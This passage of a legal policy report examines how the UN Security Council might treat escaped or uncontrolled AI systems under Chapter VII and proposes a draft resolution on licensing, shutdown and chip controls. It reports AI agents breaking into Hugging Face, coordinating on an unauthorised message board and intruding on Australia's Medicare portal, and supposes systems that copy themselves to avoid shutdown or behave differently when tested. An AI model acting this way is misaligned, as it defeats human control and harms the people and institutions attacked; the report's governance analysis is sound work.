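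The precedents don't help here. The Council made demands of Libya, Sudan and the Taliban before it found that their failure to comply was a threat. It has made no such demands about the supervision of AI developers, so no government has yet failed to meet one. It could make demands first and a determination later, but that would take years if the demands were as detailed as the subject needs. The three governments were also accused of protecting people who meant to do harm. A government that lets a careless company carry on is only lax, as most governments are about something, so the test would have to be much stricter. It might require that the government knows of a grave danger, could reduce it and persistently refuses to.

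A finding against a company would be even more novel. The Council has put companies on its sanctions lists, but it did so because they helped a government or an armed group that was already part of the threat.

A determination on these grounds would be very hard to get through the Council. The members would have to blame somebody, and the states most likely to be blamed, the United States and China, could veto the resolution.

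The legal argument from failure to control covers hosted systems well, since a developer could have prevented the harm and a state could have supervised the developer. It is also the best way to deal with a class of systems, because a government's lax oversight exists now even if no system has escaped. The argument is weakest for an escaped system. By then every government may be doing all it can to stop the system, while the danger is as great as ever. If the threat were only the failure to control the system, it would end once everyone tried hard enough, even if they didn't succeed.

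### Something like an armed group

In November 2015, after attacks in Paris and elsewhere, the Council determined that the Islamic State group was a "global and unprecedented threat to international peace and security" (resolution 2249). It did not need to find a state behind the group. The Council might make a similar determination about an AI system that kept attacking hospitals or power stations. Bengio told the Council that the agents in the summer's incidents had launched coordinated attacks and "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", which suggests the comparison with an armed group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, which looks rather like organisation. The test would presumably be whether a system can organise and sustain serious attacks, as an armed group can.

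The likeness between an AI system that nobody directs and an armed group is mostly superficial. In the law of armed conflict, an organised armed group needs a command that can give orders and enforce discipline. A thousand copies of a program may act together simply because they are copies, with none of them in command. The Council's sanctions lists identify people by their names, dates of birth and passport numbers, none of which a program has.

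Article 39 can't require that a threat be deterrable, because the Council has never asked whether suicide bombers can be deterred before calling terrorism a threat. An armed group can be deterred or bought off, and it can make peace and join a government. An AI system might also be deterred if it needed to keep running to reach its goal, since it would then have a reason to avoid anything that would get it shut down. But nobody could be sure what its goal was, and it would have little reason to trust a promise from the Council.

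A more serious objection is that people could blame the program to avoid responsibility. If the Council named a program as the perpetrator, the company that made it would have a convenient defence. In the Council's open debate of 24 November 2026, Guterres warned against using AI as an excuse when civilians die in war. "The answer must never be ‘the algorithm did it’," he said, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a related complaint at the September briefing. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that coverage of one incident had needlessly frightened the public by describing AI in human terms and using science-fiction images.

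Only an escaped system could plausibly count as a group. A hosted system is part of a company's operations, and a class of systems that have not yet escaped is like a terrorist organisation that nobody has founded. But there is little point in pretending that even an escaped system is a group to satisfy the middle form of the actor requirement, because the Council does not follow that form.

The comparison with a virus and the danger of a mistaken war make a stronger case together, because large-scale harm may not lead to war, and an incident that leads to war may do little harm by itself. Following the pattern of the Ebola resolution, the Council could first recognise that governments might mistake the system's acts for an attack, and then determine that the extent of its spread and the damage it was doing were a threat to international peace and security. That would cover most escaped systems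 worth worrying about. It would leave out most accidents on a developer's own machines, which seems right, since national authorities can deal with those.

### The case for leaving such systems out

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's point that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct doesn't settle the law. The Center makes a stronger argument in the same study when it warns that technology makes "faceless attacks" easier by obscuring who is responsible. From the outside, an AI system that nobody directs looks the same as one that a government directs secretly. If the Council treated escaped systems like natural disasters, a government could attack its neighbour with an AI agent, claim that the agent had escaped, and then vote for a resolution that deplored the attack as an accident. If the Council had to establish whose conduct was behind each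 threat, it would at least have to investigate.

The Council would also investigate badly. The study identifies five gaps. The first is that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI, and another is that it has difficulty attributing responsibility through its existing mechanisms. During the Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization could tell the Council what the disease was, roughly how many people had it and how fast it was spreading. No comparable body could go through a company's server logs and report that nobody had ordered an attack. The UN's scientific panel on AI has published findings about the Hugging Face incident, but it cannot order a company to hand over evidence.

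These are good reasons for the Council to be careful about what it says, but they don't support an actor requirement. The Council can determine that a system is dangerous, leave open whether anyone directed it, and use its power under Article 34 to investigate. An actor requirement would benefit the government in the example, because the better it hid its involvement, the longer it could keep the Council from acting.

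The opposing view is stronger as a claim about what governments have accepted. The appeal judges in the Tadić case relied on general acceptance when they extended Article 39 to civil wars, and no such acceptance exists for AI. The study fairly finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped", but it does not conclude that the article excludes undirected systems. It recommends that the Council clarify the matter and adapt its existing tools, since a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than there is now. That lack of agreement could also prevent the Council from determining that an undirected system is a threat to the peace.

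The study also suggests that debates in the Council can slowly create law, because states contribute to customary international law when they keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control". Customary law consists of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. If a duty to keep AI under human control became custom, a government could breach it, and the argument from failure to control would have the standard it now lacks. But such a duty is a long way off, because diplomats use these phrases mostly to say what would be desirable, and it is hard to show that they think the law already requires human control.

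### What governments have said in the Council

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI only in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Members also held informal meetings, including one on hate speech and disinformation and another on trustworthy AI.

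The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that Guterres warned at the 2023 meeting of a possible "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", an early reference to losing control. Russia's representative doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred to leave it to experts elsewhere. In 2024 Guterres asked for international guardrails and said that "every moment of delay" increased the risk for everyone, but much of his concern was about military uses of AI (UN Geneva, 2024).

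Bengio had already been a briefer at an open debate that South Korea's president chaired in September 2025. The United Nations record shows that he raised the loss of human control as a risk relevant to the Council, along with malicious use and the concentration of power. At the end of that year, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement acknowledged significant risks from the technology's "irresponsible use", a phrase that again suggests a human user.

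France called the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to make AI safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished the misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons, from the loss of control over it. He proposed international reporting of serious safety incidents and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In the accounts of the meeting, none of the three asked for a determination under Article 39.

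The five permanent members disagreed about what should follow. Barrot urged governments to make rules together within the United Nations. He also compared the state of AI to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew. This was about as close as any member came to describing a system that acts against everyone's wishes. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must improve their ability to prevent AI accidents, and that technology companies were right to say they could not be left to prevent disasters alone. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

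The United States and Russia were much less willing to see the United Nations act. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Council and similar bodies should share good practice and not set up "a global regulatory scheme". He added that the speed of progress was no reason to pause. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. His position resembles the argument that AI is a domestic matter under Article 2(7), although he is not reported to have cited the Charter.

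Two months later the members were again talking mostly about what people do with AI. Latvia organised the open debate of 24 November on how technology is changing conflicts and their resolution. Guterres listed three main risks: military uses, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" to develop AI. "Uncontrolled" there describes the competition, not the systems. India's ambassador was gravely concerned about misuse by "terrorists and non-State actors", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Other speakers also worried that misuse could widen conflicts and endanger civilians, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). This is limited evidence, since the topic was conflict resolution and not AI safety, but it shows that the September briefing had not changed how governments usually talk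 about AI.

### A matter for the Council is not yet a threat

AI can fall within the Council's mandate without being a threat to the peace. The Council can discuss almost anything that might affect peace and security, and putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural decision that no member can veto. The Council held its AI debates under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", which does not commit anyone to a legal position.

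Most of the strong statements about AI concern only the Security Council's mandate. The European diplomat said that loss of control falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Amodei told the members that the risks were a matter for them and not only for ministries of the economy or technology. France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it puts dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons within reach of more people. That is a good argument about misuse, but it does not show that a system nobody misuses would be a threat, or even that it would fall within the Council's mandate.

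Bengio came closer, telling the members that "this council faces an unprecedented threat". But he was an invited scientist using "threat" in its ordinary sense. Even if a member had said it, the remark would not be a determination, which the Council has to make collectively.

The Council does not appear to have made a determination about AI in any of its texts. The NYU study, which covers the Council's work up to early September 2026, mentions debates, statements and warnings, but no determination. It also describes the implications for Article 39 as underdeveloped, which would be unlikely if the Council had already applied the article to AI. News accounts of the meetings on 23 September and 24 November describe a briefing and a debate and mention no vote on a resolution. The joint statement of December 2025 came from four of the Council's fifteen members, not from the Council as a whole.

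The members have therefore neither accepted nor rejected the idea that an AI system can be a threat without anyone directing it. In September, the United States and Russia objected to international regulation, which is one possible response to a threat. A government could oppose a global regulator and still agree that a particular system spreading through other countries' hospitals and power stations was a threat to the peace. It would probably agree more readily if the system had also reached hospitals and power stations in its own country.

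## Whom can the Council bind if the source of the threat cannot be commanded?

The Security Council can bind states, and states can bind the people and companies in their territory. An AI system that nobody can command still needs computers and electricity, so the Council can often act against it through the states that govern its suppliers. This would be harder with a model that thousands of unconnected people have already downloaded. Any permanent member can also veto such measures, including the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the leading developers.

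### What members owe

Under Articles 25 and 48 of the United Nations Charter, the Council can require all members, or only some, to carry out a decision. It might therefore address an order about AI only to the few states with very large data centres, or to every state so that nobody could avoid it by moving a system abroad. Article 48 also requires members to carry out decisions through the international agencies they belong to. For AI, one of these might be the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards.

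If a state's obligations under the Charter conflict with those under any other international agreement, Article 103 gives the Charter obligations priority. Suppose a state closes a foreign-owned data centre on the Council's orders, and the owner claims compensation under an investment treaty. Article 103 protects the state only as far as the two duties conflict. If the state can close the data centre and also pay the owner, it probably has to do both. Article 103 doesn't mention national constitutions, so it can't by itself stop a judge from holding that the closure was unconstitutional.

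Almost every state is a member of the United Nations, and Security Council Report finds it uncertain whether the Council's decisions bind non-members. For AI, the main gap is Taiwan, which has no seat there and whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its government has followed some of the Council's sanctions anyway, for instance by banning trade with North Korea in 2017.

### Could the Council give orders to a company?

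Ordering a developer directly to shut down a system would be simpler than going through a government, but the Charter provides no clear basis for it, since only members agreed in Article 25 to obey the Council. Still, the Council often makes demands of people who never agreed to obey it, above all armed groups. It has had many more occasions to do so since the Cold War. Borlini, who has studied how the Council deals with non-state actors inside countries, counts 758 Chapter VII resolutions since then, compared with 22 in the previous forty-three years.

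The nearest thing to a ruling on such demands is the International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010). Kosovo's leaders had declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, while the United Nations was administering the territory under resolution 1244 of 1999. The Court had to decide whether the resolution prohibited this. In paragraphs 115 to 117 it found that the resolution mostly created duties for member states and United Nations bodies. The Council had also demanded that the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed groups stop their attacks and demilitarise, but it had told the political leaders nothing about independence, so the Court concluded that the resolution did not bar the declaration.

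The Court also observed that the Council had quite often made demands on actors other than states and intergovernmental organisations. Three resolutions of 1998 had named the Kosovo Albanian leadership and insisted, for example, that it condemn terrorism and cooperate with international monitors. Whether a resolution binds a particular actor depends on whether the Council intended to create legal obligations for that actor, which has to be determined case by case. The wording is important evidence, but the Court would consider all the relevant circumstances.

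Polackova Van der Ploeg (2020), in *The Functional Threshold*, reads the opinion as an acknowledgement that the Council can bind non-state groups directly. None of the more than forty states that took part in the proceedings denied this power. The only participants who did were the people who had issued the declaration, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. She also points to resolution 2118 of 2013, in which the Council decided that "all parties in Syria", including the rebels, must cooperate with the destruction of chemical weapons. In her view, almost thirty years without protest from states have settled the question.

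She acknowledges that mainstream scholars disagree. They hold that a treaty binds only its parties, and no rebel army or company is a party to the Charter, so the Council can reach such groups only by requiring states to pass laws or take other measures against them. The Court's opinion is fairly weak evidence against this view. The Court described what the Council had done, and because it found no relevant order to Kosovo's leaders, it did not have to decide whether such an order would have been valid. Security Council Report also notes that the Council often "appears to try to bind" non-state actors and that it remains to be seen how this practice will be viewed. *The Contemporary Legal Nature of UN Security Council Ceasefire Resolutions* (2013) finds it unclear whether even the Council's demands for ceasefires are binding, and sees an additional difficulty with armed groups.

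Even if Van der Ploeg is right, it doesn't follow that the Council can give orders to an AI company. Her examples from the Council's practice are armed groups, political factions, terrorist organisations and humanitarian bodies. She cites the legal scholar Anne Peters, who argues that the Council regulates armed groups in civil wars directly because the state does not control them. But a software company in California or Hangzhou is firmly under a state's control. Van der Ploeg thinks international law starts to regulate a group directly when states see the group's conduct as critical to whether the rules can serve their purpose. States might see AI developers that way one day, but they don't seem to yet.

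For companies, the dispute makes little practical difference. An international duty with no national law behind it would not entitle any police force to enter a data centre. In resolution 2178 of 2014, the Council demanded that "all foreign terrorist fighters disarm", according to the American Society of International Law. Few are likely to have done so because the Council told them to. But the Council's requirement that states act against them had a large effect. Human Rights Watch's *Foreign Terrorist Fighter Laws* (2016) counts at least 47 countries that had enacted measures against foreign fighters since 2013, most of them to comply with the resolution. It also warns that these measures together erode human rights, which is a risk whenever the Council leaves the details to governments.

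### From New York to a bank

The asset freezes that began with resolution 1267 show how an order reaches a private firm through states. In October 1999 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, required all states to freeze the Taliban's funds. It later extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and people associated with them, and assigned a committee of its members to keep a list of names. As Van der Ploeg stresses, sanctions of this kind create duties only for states, even though the Council aims them at particular people. A state therefore breaks an international rule if it lets a man on the list withdraw his money, although he breaks none by trying.

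Banks don't take instructions from the Security Council, so each state needs a legal instrument that turns the Council's decision into a duty for banks. In the United States, section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 can serve this purpose. It lets the President restrict economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals when the Council has decided on measures under Article 41. President George W. Bush cited it in September 2001, along with a broader law on emergency powers, when he froze the assets of suspected terrorists. Anyone who deliberately violates that freeze can go to prison for up to twenty years.

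Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government implement Article 41 measures by order and punish anyone who breaks them, although Britain now mostly relies on a sanctions law of 2018. The European Union uses regulations, which bind companies in every member state without further legislation. Regulation 881/2002 required banks to freeze the funds of everyone on the list and left the penalties to the member states. It also protected banks from liability for freezing accounts in good faith. A cloud company that had to cut off paying customers would want the same protection.

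This process can be quick when the law already exists. The Council's committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list on 17 October 2001, and the European Union added him to its own two days later.

### How a court can interrupt the chain

Kadi denied supporting terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence against him, and the Council has no court where he could have contested it. He sued in the European Union's courts instead. A lower court rejected his case in 2005, reasoning that the Charter has priority over other treaties, so the court could check the Council's decision only against the few rules that no state may ever break.

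In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that it was reviewing a European regulation, not a Council resolution, and that European laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out the Council's decisions. The regulation had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial protection and to property, so the Court annulled it as far as it concerned him. Article 25 still required the member states to freeze his assets, and the Court left the existing freeze in place for up to three months so that the European Union could correct the procedure. The European Union sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. He won a second and final victory in 2013, after the Council's committee had removed him from its list.

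The Institut de droit international (2017) sorts national and regional courts into those that refuse to review measures carrying out the Council's decisions, those that review the measures without considering the decision behind them, and those that consider both. In *Ahmed* (2010), Britain's Supreme Court struck down the main provision of an order that carried out the 1267 freezes, because the general words of the 1946 Act did not authorise ministers to deny people access to a court. Orakhelashvili, writing about English law, points out that a national court's decision can be a wrongful act under international law. A ruling that is correct under national law may therefore still put the government in breach of the Charter.

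A national legislature can also keep a Council decision from being carried out. In 1971 the US Congress allowed imports of chrome from Southern Rhodesia, although the Council had banned them and the United States had voted for the ban. A federal appeals court held in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that Congress was free to disregard the country's treaty obligations. The imports continued until 1977.

An AI company could use *Kadi* to demand a hearing and the reasons for an order to shut down its system, but the judgment would not necessarily delay the shutdown. The European Court accepted that the authorities did not have to warn Kadi before they first froze his funds, because a warning would have let him move them. An AI system that learned of an order in advance might likewise copy itself to other machines, so a court would have good reason to let the government act first and give the company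 its hearing afterwards.

### Whom an order would reach

With a hosted system, which runs on its developer's own machines, orders would pass down much as they do for a bank. The Council would order the developer's home state to have the system shut down, and the state would order the company to do it. If the machines are in a different country, the Council should bind that state too, since its police can enter the building and cut the power.

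American law may not be fully adequate for this. Section 5 is mainly about dealings with foreign countries, and Congress was not thinking of an American company's use of its own computers. The section also refers to property under American jurisdiction, which might cover a data centre in Texas, but the company's lawyers would dispute that. To be sure it could comply, the government would need a clearer law in place before the emergency.

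For an escaped system, the order would have to go to cloud companies, electricity suppliers, network operators, payment services and others who had probably done nothing wrong. The bank in the earlier example was not a terrorist either, but it could freeze an account without the holder's consent. Article 41 already includes cutting off communications among its example measures, although its drafters were thinking of communications with a hostile country.

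It would be hard to recognise what to cut off. A bank enforcing sanctions can compare its customers' names with a list, but a cloud company would need a technical description of the system, and the system might change its code or disguise its traffic. If the description were too loose, the company would also shut down innocent customers. Some owners wouldn't know that their machines had been broken into, so they wouldn't realise that an order applied to them and wouldn't act on it. Authorities can sometimes intervene directly. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, remotely deleted tools that hackers had left on hundreds of American computers, without asking the owners first. Few governments have both the skill and the legal power to do this. A country with no functioning government might have neither, so the system could survive there.

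For a class of systems that might one day escape, the order would go mainly to the developers, provided they keep their models' weights private. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. A state can order a website to remove the files, but it can't name everyone who has already downloaded them, as the 1267 sanctions system would require.

The Council could instead ask governments to adopt a general prohibition. Musmeci (2023) describes how the Council required every state to make the funding of terrorism a crime and to freeze the money "without delay", and later took a similar approach to weapons of mass destruction. Those laws are enforceable partly because large sums usually pass through banks and the materials for a nuclear bomb are scarce. By contrast, a copy of a model costs almost nothing and fits on a few disks. But a very large model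 needs a lot of computing power to run, so it could still be useful to address orders to the companies that rent out that power. For smaller models, which run on equipment that people have at home, it is hard to see whom an order could usefully bind.

### Sanctions when there is no will to change

Sanctions can coerce a wrongdoer, as with an embargo on a government that has invaded its neighbour, or they can remove a hazard. A program's lack of any will to change is an objection only to the first kind, and nothing in the Charter limits the Council to coercion. Article 41 allows measures that "give effect to its decisions", and Article 1(1) refers to the "prevention and removal" of threats. An asset freeze already does some of both. It may persuade a man to leave al-Qaeda, but even if he stays, he can't use the frozen money to buy explosives. The Council has itself described the 1267 measures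 as preventative.

The destruction of weapons is an even clearer case, because mustard gas has no will that the Council could influence and somebody has to get rid of it. In resolution 687 of 1991, the Council required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. The *UNSC Conflict Management Handbook* (2023) treats the inspection and destruction of weapons of mass destruction as a separate type of operation, as it does the response to health emergencies.

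Iraq, however, could choose whether to comply, and it obstructed the inspectors for years. To remove a hazard, the Council still needs the cooperation of whoever controls access to it. For an escaped AI system, those would be the owners and suppliers of the machines it runs on, most of whom would presumably want it removed. If a government protected the system, perhaps hoping to use it, the Council could impose sanctions on that government as it would on any other wrongdoer.

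Removing a hazard can be less fair than coercing a wrongdoer, because the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital might lose its records system because it used the same data centre as the AI, and the Charter has no provision for compensating it. Such measures are also harder to end than an embargo, which the Council can lift once the government complies, because nobody could be certain that the last copy of an escaped system was gone.

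### When the developer's home state has a veto

The United States and China could each veto any order about their own developers. Article 27(3) would not make them abstain, because it requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), which concerns regional arrangements.

The rule does not cover Chapter VII because of a bargain among the great powers. At the Dumbarton Oaks talks in 1944, Britain and the United States wanted parties to a dispute to abstain, while the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its vote even in its own case. At Yalta in February 1945, they agreed that a great power would abstain when the Council was only recommending how to settle its dispute, but would keep its veto over enforcement. None of them would have joined an organisation that could send armies against it without its consent, and trying to use force against a great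 power might have started another world war.

Suppose Australia had taken its complaint about the Medicare portal to the Council as a dispute with the United States. Under Chapter VI, the United States would have had to abstain, and the Council could have recommended a settlement but not ordered one. The United States could then have vetoed any measures under Chapter VII. An escaped system might worry every state without creating a dispute, and then nobody would have to abstain even under Chapter VI. Members have largely ignored the abstention rule anyway. The last clear example of a state abstaining because of it is Argentina in 1960, after Israeli agents kidnapped the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann there.

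If a hosted system is in a permanent member's territory, a Council order will seldom be both possible and useful. A government that wants the system shut down can usually do it under its own law, and one that doesn't will veto the resolution. The United States might be an exception, because section 5 gives the President powers only after the Council has decided on measures. A president who wanted to restrain an AI company but had no other legal power to do so could have the United States vote for a resolution and then enforce it domestically under section 5. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the United States opposes global regulation of AI. The Council would be more useful if an American company's machines were in a third country whose government refused to act, since the United States might then support an order.

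The prospects are better for an escaped system, because it could also harm the permanent members, who would need other states' help to cut it off. The developer's home state would probably insist that the resolution not blame it, and might refuse to let foreign inspectors into the developer's laboratories. Other members could accept those terms if the urgent task was to disconnect machines worldwide.

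Rules for a whole class of systems would cause more resentment. The United States and China could support strict duties for everyone and then veto any attempt to enforce them against themselves. But a resolution imposing those duties needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, at least four elected members must join them, and they could ask for something in return.

A permanent member can also use its veto to keep a measure in force. If the Council sets no end date, it needs a new decision to lift the measure, and any of the five can block that. The United States and Britain kept the sanctions on Iraq in place this way during the 1990s, long after other members wanted to ease them. With an escaped system, one of the five could claim for years that a copy might still be running, to prolong restrictions on its competitors' data centres. The Council could prevent this by giving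 the measure an expiry date, as it often does with sanctions, but then a single veto of its renewal could end it while the system was still running.

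## What could a decision aimed at a technology require?

The Security Council could order states to license AI developers, control exports of chips, admit inspectors and have dangerous systems shut down. It has given comparable orders about weapons and nuclear technology, and states obeyed some and defied others. An order about AI would face further problems because nobody has a lasting definition of a dangerous system and a model is much easier to hide than a missile.

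### What the Charter allows

In the Tadić case, the defence argued that a criminal court was nothing like the measures that Article 41 gives as examples, such as cutting off trade and communications. The ICTY appeal judges answered in paragraph 35 that these examples are "merely illustrative" and that the only condition is that a measure not involve force. They added in paragraph 36 that the United Nations can also act through its own organs, and relies on its members only because it lacks the resources. The Security Council could therefore set up its own inspectorate for data centres or tell governments to inspect them.

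Article 40, on provisional measures, would suit the first days after an incident with a hosted system. The Council could call on the developer's home state to suspend the system for thirty days and preserve its logs while the incident was investigated. The ICTY judges compared such measures to emergency police action, but they also noted a "great controversy" over whether the measures are binding. The home state could also object that the matter was domestic, because provisional measures are not enforcement measures. The Council could avoid both problems by ordering the same suspension under Article 41.

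### Earlier orders about weapons and nuclear technology

The broadest precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which addresses all states and names no target. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against anyone who tries. They must also track and guard the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports, including by checking who the final user is. The Council left the details to governments and asked them to report to a committee of its members within six months.

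Twenty-one years later, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). Only 39 had submitted action plans, which are voluntary. In September 2025 the committee approved its first guide to export controls, which is also voluntary. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, calls the guide's publication a key milestone. Nearly every government has taken the resolution seriously enough to report, but the reports can't show whether its customs officers would catch a smuggler.

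The nearest precedent for an order to pause AI development is the UN Security Council's demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Enrichment produces fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. In *Resolution 1696 (2006)*, the Council acted under Article 40 "in order to make mandatory" a suspension that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already asked for. The demand covered all enrichment, including research and development. Nobody had been harmed, and the IAEA had not found a bomb programme, but it could not rule out undeclared nuclear activities in Iran.

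Neither resolution 1696 nor resolution 1737, which followed in December 2006, expressly determines that a threat to the peace exists. In both, the Council was "concerned by the proliferation risks" of the Iranian programme. Articles 40 and 41 normally presuppose a determination, so it has to be treated as implied. The Council could use similarly vague language about AI to avoid an argument over who is behind the threat, although in Iran's case there was at least a government to address.

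Iran did not comply with the July demand, so in resolution 1737 the Council decided under Article 41 that Iran "shall without further delay suspend" enrichment, and required all states to withhold equipment, technology and technical training that could contribute to it. The Council wanted to persuade Iran to comply and to "constrain" its development of the technology. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records that Iran's representative called the suspension an "unlawful demand" that infringed his country's treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. He also pointed out that Iran had earlier kept a voluntary suspension in place for two years, with the IAEA verifying it.

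In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a deal with six powers, and the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Britain, France and Germany then used the "snapback" clause to bring the sanctions back on 27 September 2025. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Russia and China hold that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good that October. Britain insists that the sanctions are still "binding on each and every UN member state".

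The permanent members thus disagree about whether a Chapter VII order is in force. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed another year's work for the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Iran's last known stock was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade (The Siasat Daily, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*). The sanctions may have slowed the programme and helped to bring about the 2015 deal, but they never produced the lasting suspension that the Council had ordered.

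The order to Iraq went further and achieved more. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, the facilities for researching and making them, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. A special commission could then inspect those sites and any others it chose, and long-term monitoring would follow. All other states had to continue denying Iraq arms and the technology for making them.

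*Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed* reports that about a hundred experts from 23 countries oversaw the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of Iraq's chemical agents and 28,000 munitions in two years. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found that Iraq had not rebuilt its stocks. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under a trade embargo when it accepted these terms. No such pressure is available against the United States or China, and either could veto such a decision anyway.

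The Iran and Iraq resolutions each named a state that had to stop or disarm, and required other states only to stop supplying it. Resolution 1540 binds every state equally, but hardly any government defended the trade it forbids. None of these resolutions restricts an ordinary commercial industry in every country, as strict rules for AI would.

### A draft in six clauses

The following draft is this report's illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that the Council has determined that AI systems likely to escape control are a threat to the peace, and that it is acting under Chapter VII. A "covered system" is an AI system above a threshold of size or ability.

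1. All states shall require developers and operators of covered systems to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and shall warn any other state affected.
2. States shall ensure that whoever runs a covered system in their territory can shut it down at any time.
3. States shall prohibit anyone from training or running a covered system in their territory without a licence.
4. All states shall prevent the export of advanced AI chips to buyers who lack such a licence or refuse checks on how they use the chips.
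5. States that issue licences shall admit international inspectors to the licensed sites.
6. If the Council finds that a particular system has escaped, all states shall, for ninety days, have it disconnected wherever it runs in their territory.

If OpenAI had been required to report incidents within 72 hours, the American authorities would have known about the Medicare intrusion by 14 August, nearly four weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. The deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion any sooner, so companies would also have to keep logs and review them regularly. Otherwise, companies could reduce the number of incidents they had to report by checking less often. Regulators could check compliance by auditing samples of the logs and comparing companies' reports with those of victims. A reporting requirement helps most with hosted systems, but a report might also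 be the first sign that a system has escaped. Over time, the reports would show which classes of systems are dangerous.

To meet the shutdown duty, a company would need an up-to-date list of every place its system runs, including customers' and cloud providers' machines, and a way to cut the system off from outside accounts. A regulator could visit unannounced and ask for a drill, although a system able to recognise a test might behave differently in a real emergency. The duty is meant for hosted systems and might prevent some escapes, but it would come too late for a system that had already escaped. If a developer has published a model's weights, no single operator can shut down every copy.

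Licensing is aimed at the class of systems that might escape. Before a large training run, the company would have to apply to the authorities, submit its safety plans and wait for an answer. Runs of that size need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so officials could compare the licences with chip purchases and electricity bills. But a government could approve every application and still comply on paper. Resolution 1540 has the same gap, since its committee collects reports on "appropriate effective" laws but cannot force a state to improve them.

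Chip controls would also mainly concern the class of systems, because an escaped system would use machines already installed. The clause would bind all states but matter mainly for the few that make or resell advanced chips. Manufacturers would have to identify their customers and track resellers. Resolution 1737 contains a useful model. For some nuclear goods, it required the exporting state to secure a right to verify where and how Iran used them, and to notify the Council's committee within ten days of a sale. Inspectors could likewise visit a data centre to check whether the chips were there. But China would have little reason to vote for this clause. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a ban on selling to unlicensed buyers would not oblige American companies to sell to licensed Chinese buyers.

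An inspection requirement would be addressed to the states with large data centres. A company would have to let inspectors count its chips, read its training records and interview staff, but it should not have to hand over the weights. The state's own compliance would be easy to judge, since everyone would know if it turned inspectors away. Inspection would help with hosted systems and with the class as a whole. If a system had already escaped, inspectors could only study how it got out and help describe it.

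That description would be essential for the clause on joint action, the only one of the six written for an escaped system. Cloud companies, network operators and owners of infected machines would have to look for the system, disconnect it and keep an isolated copy as evidence. Governments would report what they had found, while technical experts watched for further activity. In resolution 687, the Council told all states to make sure that Iraq and people there could not sue over contracts that the embargo had disrupted. A similar rule could protect a cloud company from lawsuits by its customers. Unlike Iraq, though, most of those customers would be innocent, so governments ought to compensate them.

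### Which systems would the order cover?

Legislators have mostly defined powerful AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can easily estimate this number in advance from how many chips they will use and for how long. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

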